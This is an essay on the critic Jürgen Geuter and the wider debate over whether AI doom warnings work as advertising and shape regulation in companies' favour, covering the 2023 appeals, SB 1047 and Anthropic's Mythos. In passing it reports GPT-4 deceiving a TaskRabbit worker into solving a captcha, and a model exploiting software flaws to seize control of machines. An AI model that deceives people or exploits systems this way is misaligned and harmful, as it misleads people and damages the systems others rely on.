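# Jürgen Geuter on the political function of AI safety and doom rhetoric

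## Jürgen Geuter and the AI warnings of 2023

Jürgen Geuter is a German computer scientist and critic of technology who often publishes under the name tante, German for "aunt". He writes about how technological promises affect politics and working life, and has written about artificial intelligence since at least 2017. In the spring of 2023, two short public appeals, one for a pause in AI development and one about the risk of human extinction, brought the idea that AI might destroy humanity to the attention of newspapers and governments. Critics replied that such warnings help the companies that build AI. Geuter belongs to the same broad camp as those critics, but they have made the argument more fully than he has.

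Geuter holds a diploma in computer science with a minor in philosophy and no longer has any ties to academia. *KI vs. Demokratie* (Geuter, 2024), the notice for a panel discussion in Graz, describes him as an independent theorist and a "de-evangelist and luddite". He has written for outlets including ZEIT Online, Spiegel Online, WIRED and the German technology site Golem. His day job is research director at ART+COM Studios in Berlin, which designs interactive installations. This account draws on his essays, a journal article and published material from his talks, but not on his blog.

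Geuter means the word "Luddite" seriously. The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed hundreds of mechanical looms in 1811 and 1812, until the state made the offence punishable by death. In *Die Ludditen hatten recht* ("The Luddites were right"), a talk in Bremen about AI and work, Geuter (2026) argued that they were fighting the industrialists, whose use of the machines threatened their independence and livelihood, rather than machines as such. He sees the same thing happening now. Employers cut jobs "because of AI" whether or not the software can do the work, and the story that AI can do everything weakens the position of anyone who asks for a raise. His example was the payments company Klarna, which had to hire people again after such cuts; he wondered whether the new staff earn as much as the old staff did. His argument holds even if the story is false, and the critics of AI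 warnings rely on the same kind of reasoning.

Geuter was already analyzing corporate appeals to the public in 2016. A court had ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers, and Apple refused in an open letter that warned of danger to all its customers. In an essay for the website of the journal boundary 2, Geuter examined the court order and found that it named one phone by serial number and let Apple keep the special software on its own premises. He was troubled that the public cheered a company for casting itself as the guardian of liberty against a legitimate court, and he thought it too simple to explain the letter as public relations. He drew no link to AI in that essay. *Artificial Saviors*, which he published on the same site a year later under the name tante, discusses AI as a substitute religion.

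His later work focuses on innovation. *Empty Innovation* (tante, 2024), a talk at the re:publica conference in Berlin, introduced his term for new technology that organisations adopt because it is innovative, without measurable progress on the problem it is said to solve. *KI* (Geuter, 2024), an article for the left-wing social science journal PROKLA, applied the term to AI. In *Glaubt nicht alles, was ihr glaubt* ("Don't believe everything you believe"; tante, 2025), a talk in Vienna, he criticised his own side, the advocates of open software and open data, remarking that transparency without power is "bullshit". In *KI bedeutet am Ende mehr Arbeit* ("AI means more work in the end"; Geuter, 2026), a September interview with the business magazine Surplus, he discussed the hype about generative AI and how companies can resist it.

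### The argument in outline

Doom rhetoric here means public warnings that AI may kill or subjugate humanity, considered for their effects as well as their truth. Its political function is its effect on the distribution of power, intended or not. AI safety is broader and includes research and policy meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control. Many people who work on AI safety do not predict doom.

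The critics' argument has three steps. The first is that the warnings work as advertising, because a company that says its product might end the world is also telling customers and investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The second is that the warnings give companies influence over regulation. Frightened officials look for people who understand the danger and turn to the companies, which then help to write their own rules. When rules end up serving the industry they were meant to restrain, this is usually called regulatory capture. The third is that the warnings distract from present harms, because time and money spent on preventing a future catastrophe are not spent on addressing discrimination, surveillance or bad working conditions today.

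None of this requires the warnings to be false or the people who issue them to be lying, since a true warning can also sell a product. Showing that a warning is convenient for a company therefore doesn't show that it is wrong. Each step also needs its own evidence, because a firm could win customers with a warning and still end up with a law it opposes.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

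The first appeal came in March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its open letter, usually called the pause letter, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released the GPT-4 language model two weeks earlier. IR Impact's *Is Elon Musk’s call for a pause on AI the right move?* (2023) quotes the letter's demands that the pause be "public and verifiable" and cover all key actors, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. The letter also called for new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability when AI causes harm.

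The letter's best-known passage is a series of four questions about whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of civilisation. The letter thus mixed familiar worries with apocalyptic ones, which both its supporters and its opponents tend to forget.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published within days of the letter, the institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and with the heads of several AI-focused organisations. By then more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed. Among the signatories, the technology news site The Decoder named Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque of the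 AI company Stability AI, three researchers from Google's DeepMind, and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about language models. Some names were fake because the letter leaked before the institute had a way to check them.

Holger Hoos, a computer scientist in Germany, gave a more ordinary reason for signing than fear of the end of the world. In the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI*, he said he wanted time to find the weaknesses of current systems and work out which rules they need. As the interview's title suggests, he also wanted Europe to spend more on AI.

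The second appeal came at the end of May, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Its supporters included leading scientists. Karl von Wendt, interviewed by Heil in *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?*, pointed to Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. But Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Microsoft's head of technology also signed, and the German radical-left magazine Wildcat thought it hard to imagine "a more obscene form of advertising for your own product". That September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual speech to the European Parliament.

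The argument about political function should treat the letter and the extinction statement separately, though people often conflate them. The letter specified a threshold, a period and a fallback, and it would have halted the leading companies' work on their next models for half a year. Altman and Hassabis did not sign it. The extinction statement set a priority but left open what anyone should do about it, so a company could sign it and continue training models. The suspicion that the warnings were advertising therefore fits the statement better than the letter. It is a little odd, then, that the most detailed objections came in March, against the letter, which asked more of the industry.

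### Objections and answers

The linguist Emily Bender objected almost immediately in a post titled *Policy makers: Please don't fall for the distractions of #AIhype*. She argued that the letter's talk of nonhuman minds was hype, which helps the people who build these systems sell them. This is the advertising step, stated plainly, and the post's title already contains the step about distraction. Rehm (2023), a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, forwarded the post to a technical mailing list the next day, commenting that the letter was "nothing but hype". The objection therefore had some support within AI research, and not only among its ethicists.

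In a footnote, the letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models that Bender had written with Timnit Gebru, then at Google, and others. According to *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype*, an essay in UMBAU, a journal of the Karlsruhe University of Arts and Design, the letter misused the paper to support an apocalyptic scenario. Bender, Gebru and the former Google researchers Margaret Mitchell and Meredith Whittaker replied that the danger had never been an AI that grows too powerful. They had been warning for years about the concentration of power, the reproduction of oppression and the waste of energy. The essay also complains about who gets a hearing, since Gebru lost her job at Google after a dispute over the paper, while the press praised Hinton for leaving the company to warn about AI.

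The essay takes its title from "criti-hype", a word that Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined for criticism that accepts a technology's exaggerated claims and turns them into warnings. Vinsel's examples included academic work such as Shoshana Zuboff's on surveillance capitalism. The UMBAU essay extends the word to the pause letter and the newspapers that repeated it. But the label fits only if the claims are exaggerated, and the essay settles that question by describing ChatGPT as a text generator with no idea what it is doing. A reader who expects much more from the technology will see an ordinary warning rather than criti-hype.

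The essay illustrates the second step with one telling example, a meeting between President Biden and the heads of Microsoft, Google and other AI companies. Biden called AI extremely powerful and extremely dangerous, and said he hoped they could explain what was most needed to protect society. The essay calls asking the owners of a problematic technology for the remedy "as undemocratic as it is absurd". The meeting shows that the companies had access to the president, which is a condition for capture, but not what they got out of it.

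The Future of Life Institute responded to several of these objections in its FAQ. It answered the charge of hype by saying that current systems already competed with humans at many tasks, and that many leading scientists thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that rival the best humans at almost anything, was achievable. It acknowledged that it might be wrong. For readers who still thought AGI was hype, it listed dangers that do not depend on AGI: researchers had shown in 2022 that a drug-design model could design biochemical weapons, and GPT-4 had tricked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a captcha.

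This is a reasonable defence of the letter's premises, but it leaves half of Bender's complaint unanswered. She had also objected that the letter helps those selling AI, which it may do even if its premises are true. The institute also noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had acknowledged the risks and called for regulation, and it believed that they would privately welcome a pause but feared their competitors. A critic can take the same calls for regulation as a sign that the companies expect to gain from it, and public statements alone cannot settle which reading is right.

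Asked whether it was indifferent to present harms, the institute replied "Absolutely not". It named discrimination, misinformation, harm to workers, environmental damage and the concentration of economic power, a list very close to its critics' own, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for arms control on autonomous weapons. It called these "not mutually exclusive challenges". The reply refutes the claim that the institute ignored such harms, but whether its letter drew other people's attention away from them is a separate, empirical question.

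A suspicion of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, underlies this dispute. The UMBAU essay counts the institute among longtermism's promoters. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, once a longtermist, told Menhard in *An odd and peculiar ideology* that it is a dangerous ideology and the central school of thought of technology magnates such as Musk and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn. Critics worry that someone who weighs trillions of possible future people against those alive now will find today's injustices small. But longtermism explains less about the two appeals than its critics suppose, because anyone who thinks AI might kill people now living has reason enough to sign, whatever they believe about the far future. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) offers a middle position. The Berlin organisation works mainly on current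 harms, but its paper takes long-term risks seriously, finds gaps in longtermism, and rejects AGI as the sole focus.

The dispute continues. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) mocked a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders had held with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as part of the senator's "descent into doomerism". Doomerism is the critics' word for the view that advanced AI will probably cause catastrophe. By September, AI companies themselves were making headlines by saying they wanted to slow down. Lagozinski (2026), in *Debatte über künstliche Intelligenz*, reported in the Berlin daily taz that experts did not think altruism was the motive.

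### Geuter's own response

A search of Geuter's work outside his blog found no response to either document. *Artificial Saviors* came out six years before them. The PROKLA article appeared in December 2024, when both appeals were well known, but neither it nor the slides from Vienna and Bremen mention them. He may well have commented on the blog or in a podcast, so the lack of a response in these works is little evidence of his opinion. But it does mean that we cannot simply attribute Bender's charge, the criti-hype label and the attack on longtermism to him.

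Geuter comes closest in an aside in PROKLA, where he writes that, absurdly, it is mainly the firms building ever larger systems and letting them loose on the world that stoke the fear of AI subjugating humanity. He does not say what the firms gain by this, and he does not mention regulation in the passage. In Bremen, he also had an obvious opportunity to address the warnings when he discussed the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, who had signed the extinction statement. He talked about Amodei's forecast that AGI would arrive in 2026 or 2027 and about the promise of benevolent machine geniuses, but did not discuss the warnings.

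## Why Geuter treats promises of salvation and warnings of doom as one story

Geuter has written far more about people who expect AI to save the world than about those who expect it to end the world. He links the two groups in only a few sentences, most of them in pieces about other subjects, so a reader has to assemble his reasons for doing so.

The earliest of these pieces is *Artificial Saviors*, a 2017 essay that Geuter published as tante. Western culture, he writes, has long pictured the future through thinking machines such as Rosie, the robot maid in the cartoon *The Jetsons*, and HAL 9000, the cruel computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *Space Odyssey* series. These stories leave us expecting that strong AI will arrive unless some catastrophe intervenes, and that it will be either a merciless power or a set of "machines of loving grace" that free us from work. (The phrase comes from a poem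 by Richard Brautigan, and Amodei later made it the title of an essay on the benefits of AI.) Both futures take the machines' arrival for granted and differ only in how the machines will treat us.

### A faith presented as science

In Geuter's account, the old stories gained new force when engineers changed how they build AI. Researchers used to write down facts and logical rules, which anyone who could read the code could check. That approach failed because language and human affairs were too inconsistent for the rules. A neural network learns from examples instead. To make one that recognises cats, engineers show it many pictures, and training strengthens the connections that lead to correct answers. The finished network may work very well, but nobody can say what a weight of 1.65 on one of its connections means.

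Geuter concludes that belief has replaced inspection. He calls this belief immune to criticism because, when a system fails badly, its defenders tend to reply that it needs more training and more data. He gives the example of Google's photo service, which labelled people of colour as gorillas in 2015. Google blocked the label and promised a long-term solution. But Geuter is too quick to call the belief immune, because the defenders are predicting that more data will improve the system, and events can refute that prediction.

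Geuter is most interested in the believers he calls "singulatarians" (his spelling). They expect AI systems to improve themselves in ever faster cycles until they surpass all human intelligence, which they call the singularity. Geuter quotes Ray Kurzweil of Google, who wrote that a computer with human intelligence "will necessarily roar past it". In Geuter's account, the believers have a god that nobody can understand, eternal life for those who upload their minds to machines, and priests such as Kurzweil to explain what the god wants. He says the possibility of an AI seizing power by force is always at the back of their minds, but most of them think we should hand power over willingly. Apart from the merciless machines in the opening, that is nearly all he says about doom in the essay.

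He objects that supporters of the new religion "propose it as science", though he doesn't object to a new religion as such. Children learn at school to be wary of opinion and belief, while the public expects scientists to be impartial and extends some of that trust to programmers. When a programmer presents a hope about the future as a technical finding, listeners aren't as cautious as they would be with a sermon.

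If software is intelligent, it seems to make its own decisions, and whoever bought it and set its goals can disclaim responsibility for those decisions. Facebook, in Geuter's example, refused for years to take responsibility for what its platform showed people and blamed "the algorithm". Police forces use software to predict where crimes will happen. Because the data come from racist policing, the predictions send officers back to the same people, with the apparent authority of a neutral machine. Geuter borrows the technologist Maciej Cegłowski's line that machine learning "is like money laundering for bias".

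Whether an AI is imagined as rescuing humanity or subjugating it, it is presented as an independent agent, so the company that built it no longer seems to be in charge. This is the strongest reason for treating the two futures as one story, although Geuter makes the argument only about machines that are supposed to help.

Geuter writes that the proponents of AI are selling "a society where they are in power", but he adds almost at once that the development is "not a conspiracy or an evil plan". He traces it to a society desperate for answers, technologists eager to supply them and an old faith in progress. His claim is therefore about what the story does, whatever its tellers intend. Even if Kurzweil believes every word he writes, his story can still move power towards people like him, so the sincerity of believers doesn't refute the argument. But Geuter still has to show that the story does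 move power, and his evidence is a handful of examples. His remedies are modest. He wants developers to examine their training data and involve the people whom a system might harm, and he wants the public to hold the organisations that deploy it responsible.

### From religion to innovation

Seven years later, in the PROKLA article, Geuter wrote about AI mainly as an innovation, though he still wrote of prophets. In 1955, the founders of AI research set out to discover how machines could use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Geuter argued that today's promises continue that story, but that most of what we call AI is a large statistical system that extracts patterns from data and reproduces them. Yet people credit these systems with anything from the subjugation of humanity to a shortcut to paradise. Most commentators, whether they warn of the apocalypse or are "prophets of redemption",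 agree that AI is the greatest innovation in decades, if not longer.

That sentence is the closest Geuter comes to claiming that doomerism and boosterism, the promotion of AI as a source of vast benefits, are the same hype. His own claim is narrower, since he writes of "most voices" and says only what they agree on. He also calls the firms' part in stoking the fear absurd, which suggests he has not decided that the warnings are advertising, because then the firms' behavior would make sense to him.

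Geuter argues that an organisation that accepts the shared belief needs no further reason to adopt AI, and that this is how empty innovation spreads. The belief also lets people put off acting today, because they expect AI to be a "meta-innovation" that will solve their problems later. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said on a panel in October 2024 that AI's need for energy was practically unlimited, that we would miss the climate targets anyway, and that we should bet on AI to solve our problems eventually. Geuter replies that we have known for decades how to protect the climate. He repeated this in his 2026 interview with Surplus, where he said that many people simply dislike the answers. He makes the same point about nursing homes, where bad working conditions cause the shortage of staff and a chatbot cannot feed or wash anyone.

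Geuter's language about motives has hardened since 2017. In Bremen in January 2026, he endorsed the researcher Ali Alkhatib's description of AI as an ideological project to shift power and autonomy from individuals and organisations to central monopolies. The technology site OSNews quotes a passage from his 2026 essay on AI and fascism. In it he describes a reading of AI as a machine that lets a technological elite decide what counts as true and so control everyone else, and he calls this a fascist project. A project has people who pursue it, so the passage comes closer to alleging the evil plan that he denied in 2017. His argument about function doesn't depend on this claim about intent, which is much harder to prove.

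Geuter's examples of postponement are all promises. He gives no case in which a warning of doom led a ministry to buy useless software or a politician to give up on the climate. *Looking At What Is* (2025), an announcement by the non-profit Tactical Tech of a session with him, connects promises and warnings more loosely. It says that people usually discuss technology in terms of opportunities and risks, and assume that innovation is the main path to a better future, even if it needs some regulation. This description fits a cautious minister, but not people who want to stop the technology altogether.

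### Agreement about power, disagreement about policy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do want to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, through an international agreement. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, and the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sums up their view. PauseAI's *Wir können den KI-Kontrollverlust noch verhindern* ("We can still prevent the loss of control over AI"), a German campaign page, demands such a treaty, lasting until someone can build these systems safely, and offers the institute's draft as one possible text. The pause letter asked for six months, whereas this halt would have no fixed end.

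Two groups can share a premise without telling the same story. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power agree that splitting atoms releases enormous energy, but they don't belong to the same movement. Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of what boosters say about how powerful AI could become, but they draw a conclusion from it that would end the leading companies' main project.

Geuter could answer that the two camps have a common ancestry. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, so he comes from the milieu that Geuter described in 2017. This explains the shared vocabulary, but a common origin doesn't make the demands the same. A better answer is that speakers don't control how others use their words. A company can repeat the premise that AI is immensely powerful and ignore the demand to stop building it. But then a warning's function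 depends on who takes it up and what they do with it, which nobody can tell from its content alone.

The idea that promises and warnings form one story fits best when the same person makes both, as Amodei does. He has promised benevolent machine geniuses, but in September 2026 he also warned that AI could cripple large parts of the internet or help bioterrorists, and he asked the US government to steer AI research. According to Reinboth, in *Die seltsamen Warnungen der KI-Bosse, verständlich erklärt* ("The strange warnings of the AI bosses, clearly explained"), Musk, Hassabis and Altman agreed with him. Reinboth told readers they had no need to be afraid, because Amodei had other reasons for his demand. But he also mentioned an Anthropic researcher who is hard to describe as a promoter of the product, because he had resigned a week earlier out of fear that his own work was too dangerous.

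Amodei's examples also differ from the stories in *Artificial Saviors*. His bioterrorism warning involves a person who uses a machine for a purpose, so the user's role is clear, though the warning may still distract from the company that supplied the machine.

Karl von Wendt conceded to Heil that warnings from Musk and Altman invite suspicion, but pointed out that companies are not the only ones warning. After Amodei's appeal, Germany's Science Media Center collected statements from nine researchers. In *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* ("Is slower AI research necessary?"), Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues (2026) supported regulation and evaluation and considered the risks real but hard to measure. People like these fit neither group in Geuter's contrast between prophets of apocalypse and prophets of redemption.

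### Pattern statistics and the proofs of 2026

A simpler explanation for the two camps' agreement is that they are right. If AI really is the greatest innovation in decades, two groups with opposite aims can both notice it, and "hype" is the wrong word. Geuter's argument therefore depends on his premise that current AI is pattern statistics sold as something more.

In PROKLA, Geuter compared a language model to a smartphone keyboard. The model repeatedly computes the most probable next word, with no coherent thought behind the text and no regard for the real world. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such indifference to truth bullshit. Geuter offers evidence that this undermines the promised productivity gains. In a study by the company Uplevel, software developers who used AI assistance had up to 41 percent more bugs in their code. Australia's financial regulator tried AI summaries,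 which Geuter says were so poor that checking and correcting them took longer than writing summaries by hand. Both tests concern systems from 2024 or earlier, and 41 percent is an upper limit, not a typical result.

Geuter also concedes that some advances in AI are real innovations that have changed many people's daily lives. The transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, brought very good automatic translation, though he doubts that professional translators feel enriched by it. AI has also become clearly better at recognising objects in images, and it can help with some steps of medical diagnosis. The concession on translation weakens his argument more than he admits because, as he explains, most of the large language models that he compares to a phone keyboard also use the transformer. If pattern statistics can translate well, we cannot tell what a system is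 unable to do just by calling it "pattern statistics".

The evidence Geuter presented in Bremen was newer and, on the whole, better. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, had found that experienced open-source programmers took longer with AI assistants but felt more productive. In an MIT study, 95 percent of the companies examined saw no return on their AI spending. A third study, of 25,000 jobs, found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation. The last two studies concern AI's effects on profits and wages rather than its abilities.

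The events of 2026 contradict him on that question. At the end of the PROKLA article, he asked how we are supposed to find new solutions in the data of the past. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged the proof's construction to be completely new. The old figures on bugs are also a poor guide to current software work. Decrypt (October 2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* that AI now writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, although a human still has to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of the changes. In 2017, Geuter had treated as dogma the reply that the systems needed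 more training and more data, but even that turned out to be a fairly good forecast.

Geuter can therefore no longer treat the belief in AI's extraordinary power as an error both camps share, but he can still object to the claims each camp adds to it. A proof of a conjecture doesn't show that AI will solve the climate crisis, as Schmidt hopes, or that it will kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. His test for empty innovation also still works, because it depends on whether a particular purchase solves a particular problem. A nursing home short of staff, for example, gains little from software that can prove theorems.

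Geuter's argument about responsibility holds up best because it never depended on the systems being weak. OpenAI's new proof helps show where the argument applies. The company published the proof with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, so mathematicians can be sure of the result without trusting the network that found it. In 2017, Geuter imagined a machine that gives one patient a 33 percent chance of survival and another 45 percent, and asked who should get the heart transplant. No program can check the answer to that question, and both patients depend on the hospital that chose the machine and decided how much weight to give its numbers.

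## Whether warnings from AI companies work as advertising and shape regulation in their favour

The arguments that AI companies' warnings work as advertising and shape regulation in their favour come from other people, and Geuter makes neither in full. He comes closest to the first in *Artificial Saviors*, where he discusses the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's 2011 declaration that software was "eating the world". He tells readers to be sceptical of such statements, because the investor is probably pitching his latest investment, but adds that Andreessen was right. So he accepted in 2017 that a forecast can be both a sales pitch and true. But Andreessen was boasting, and Geuter doesn't apply the remark to warnings. In PROKLA, he mentions regulation only as one more thing that politicians want to be innovative about.

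### How a danger can sell a product

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about how the press covers technology, set out the advertising argument in April 2023. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, she collected Sam Altman's remarks about his fears, including that people should be happy OpenAI was "a little bit scared" of its own work. She argued that the fear is the marketing. She quoted the journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote that a company needn't worry about scaring off customers when it is selling "the fearsome power that your service promises". She also borrowed a comparison from Joseph Bernstein's writing about Facebook. People who blamed Brexit on Facebook's political ads were also telling every advertiser that Facebook could persuade anyone of anything.

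A warning makes the company look responsible as well as making its product look powerful. According to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff wrote that the people behind the extinction statement were essentially saying "hold me back!" Trent argued in *Anthropic's Mythos* that stories about a model too powerful to release send curious readers to the models that Anthropic does sell.

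All this shows that AI companies have an incentive to issue warnings, which is also what The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* set out to show in 2023. To show that the warnings work as advertising, a critic would need customers who bought because of a warning, investors who gave it as a reason, or a rise in sales that the product's quality can't explain. The critics offer little of this evidence. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine joked that Altman got OpenAI to a valuation of $150 billion by saying that nobody should allow it to build its product, but OpenAI also had the most popular chatbot in the world. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), a journal article on how ChatGPT became a phenomenon, counts the pairing of apocalypse with a quasi-religious calling among the elements of the hype, but this is evidence about the story the press spread, and only indirectly about what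 people bought.

Companies whose leaders dismissed the warnings provide a rough comparison. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI, and in 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Neither man has had trouble finding money for AI. Fear may still help a young, unknown company, but the industry doesn't depend on it.

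The advertising has also given the public a worse view of AI. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* describes founders who told people that AI might replace them, or worse, and then seemed baffled when people believed it. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in August, Amodei accepted that the public has a negative view of AI but blamed decades of distrust in companies and governments rather than his own warnings. Either way, warnings that impress investors can also frighten voters, and a company that needs permission to build data centres needs the support of both groups.

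### What capture would look like in the record

Regulatory capture is harder to show. The evidence would be that officials repeat the companies' warnings, that demands from their lobbying papers turn up in the law, and that the costs fall mainly on smaller rivals, which can't afford the lawyers and audits that a large firm can.

People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture disagree about what the companies want. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state laws that hurt start-ups. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, instead expects laws that permit surveillance and pollution and free the companies from oversight. Both predict that smaller competitors will suffer.

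Kayser-Bril's article for AlgorithmWatch, *How “existential risk” became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026), makes the best case that the warnings changed officials' minds. In 1953, as evidence against smoking mounted, American tobacco executives decided to ask for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead draw attention to future dangers. He notes that an American government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023, von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. She later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. Kayser-Bril's explanation, like Geuter's, doesn't require a conspiracy. He doubts that AI executives planned this in secret and thinks it more likely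 that they saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

He shows that the companies' language reached the top of the Commission, but its connection to the weakening of the Act is less clear. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a liberal German organisation, dates the EU's retreat to about a year after it adopted the Act and associates it with a different argument. By then the major AI companies were still invoking an overwhelmingly powerful machine, but now to oppose regulation, arguing that democracies had to hurry to build AGI before China did.

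OpenAI's own lobbying fits the theory badly. In May 2023 Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license the most capable models. Critics of the industry often cite this testimony, because licences can keep competitors out. But later that month OpenAI proposed exempting companies and open-source projects below a high threshold, and Congress never created the agency. In Europe the company had already asked for less regulation. Billy Perrigo reported in Time in June 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. It did not want the EU's AI Act to treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. The draft that the European Parliament approved did not do so, although the final Act puts extra duties on the most powerful of them. This looks like successful lobbying, but in it OpenAI played down the danger, half a year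 before the pause letter.

The Observer's *The doomsday mirage* (2026), an opinion piece in an American student newspaper, points out that Altman turned to sweeping manifestos in 2024 and 2025, as politics became more hostile to regulation. In May 2025 he told senators that it would be "disastrous" to make companies get government approval before releasing a model. This reversal makes his 2023 testimony look opportunistic. It also means that OpenAI ended up opposing the measure through which it was supposed to capture its regulators.

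A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, provides a cleaner test. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The threshold spared most small companies, so the bill offered large firms little chance to burden smaller rivals, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some, and then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but he vetoed the bill. The following year OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's investment firm helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million to spend against strict state rules.

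Anthropic fits the theory of regulatory capture better. In 2025 it endorsed California's SB 53, a milder law that makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic already published such a framework, so the law required little new of it and bound competitors who had promised less. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), no AI laboratory has pushed harder for regulation. Anthropic has proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, to screen advanced models before release. In July 2026 it was also the only leading laboratory that refused to sign an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run without paying the developer. These free models undercut the closed models that Anthropic sells access to.

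Yet Google and OpenAI also sell closed models, and they signed. Amodei said that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open models, and he called the less capable ones "a public good". He does want tighter controls on the export of advanced chips to authoritarian governments, which would hold back the Chinese laboratories that dominate open-weight AI. A critic can reasonably see self-interest in that, but it is harder to argue that Anthropic has much influence over regulators, at least in Washington. The Pentagon blacklisted the company in February after a dispute over using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Axios found it isolated in nearly every major policy fight.

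### The model that was too dangerous to release

Anthropic's Mythos is a test case for both arguments. The public first heard of the model in March 2026, through a data leak. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that on 7 April Anthropic gave a preview to selected technology and security companies and refused to release the model to anyone else until safeguards were in place. The company said Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Under the name Project Glasswing, it offered Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and others up to $100 million in free use of the model, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers exploited them.

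In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus relayed an objection from a friend in cybersecurity that Anthropic was announcing a powerful model that outsiders could not evaluate. Outsiders did not know how much human experts had helped or under what conditions the model had found the security flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that Anthropic had not reported how many of the flaws had been validated. Anthropic had a good reason for some of the secrecy, since 99 percent of the flaws were still unfixed and publishing them would have helped attackers.

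Outsiders could check a few of the flaws. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system, and let an attacker crash computers running it. Developers repaired it, along with a chain of bugs in Linux that had let the model take full control of a machine. These repairs don't confirm the thousands of other flaws that Anthropic claimed, but they show that the April announcement was based on at least some real flaws.

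On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model that anyone could use. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week earlier, and that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's next most advanced model. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, said the company was now more confident in its guardrails, which block risky requests about subjects such as biology and cybersecurity and pass most of them to the older, weaker model.

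Marcus had credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint" in April, but in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* he called the episode "scare, hype, release". He traced the routine to 2019, when OpenAI described its GPT-2 model as too dangerous to release in full and then released it. Some of the people behind that announcement, including Amodei, went on to found Anthropic. He also pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply after the April warnings. It reached $965 billion in May. But Anthropic also had very good models to sell. *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Fable 5 had the broadest knowledge of any model it had tested. The comparison with GPT-2 also leaves out that Anthropic restricted Mythos 5, the version without Fable's safeguards, to vetted partners.

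Anthropic's actions are consistent with both advertising and sincere concern. The dramatic announcement, famous partners and high price are what we would expect if the warning was advertising, while the delay, help for defenders and filters are what we would expect if the concern was sincere. Other details are more informative. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could not replace human experts in developing chemical or biological weapons, which is an odd thing to volunteer if it was using fear to sell the model. On the other hand, a company worried only about security could have let independent testers publish their results before it made claims about every major operating system.

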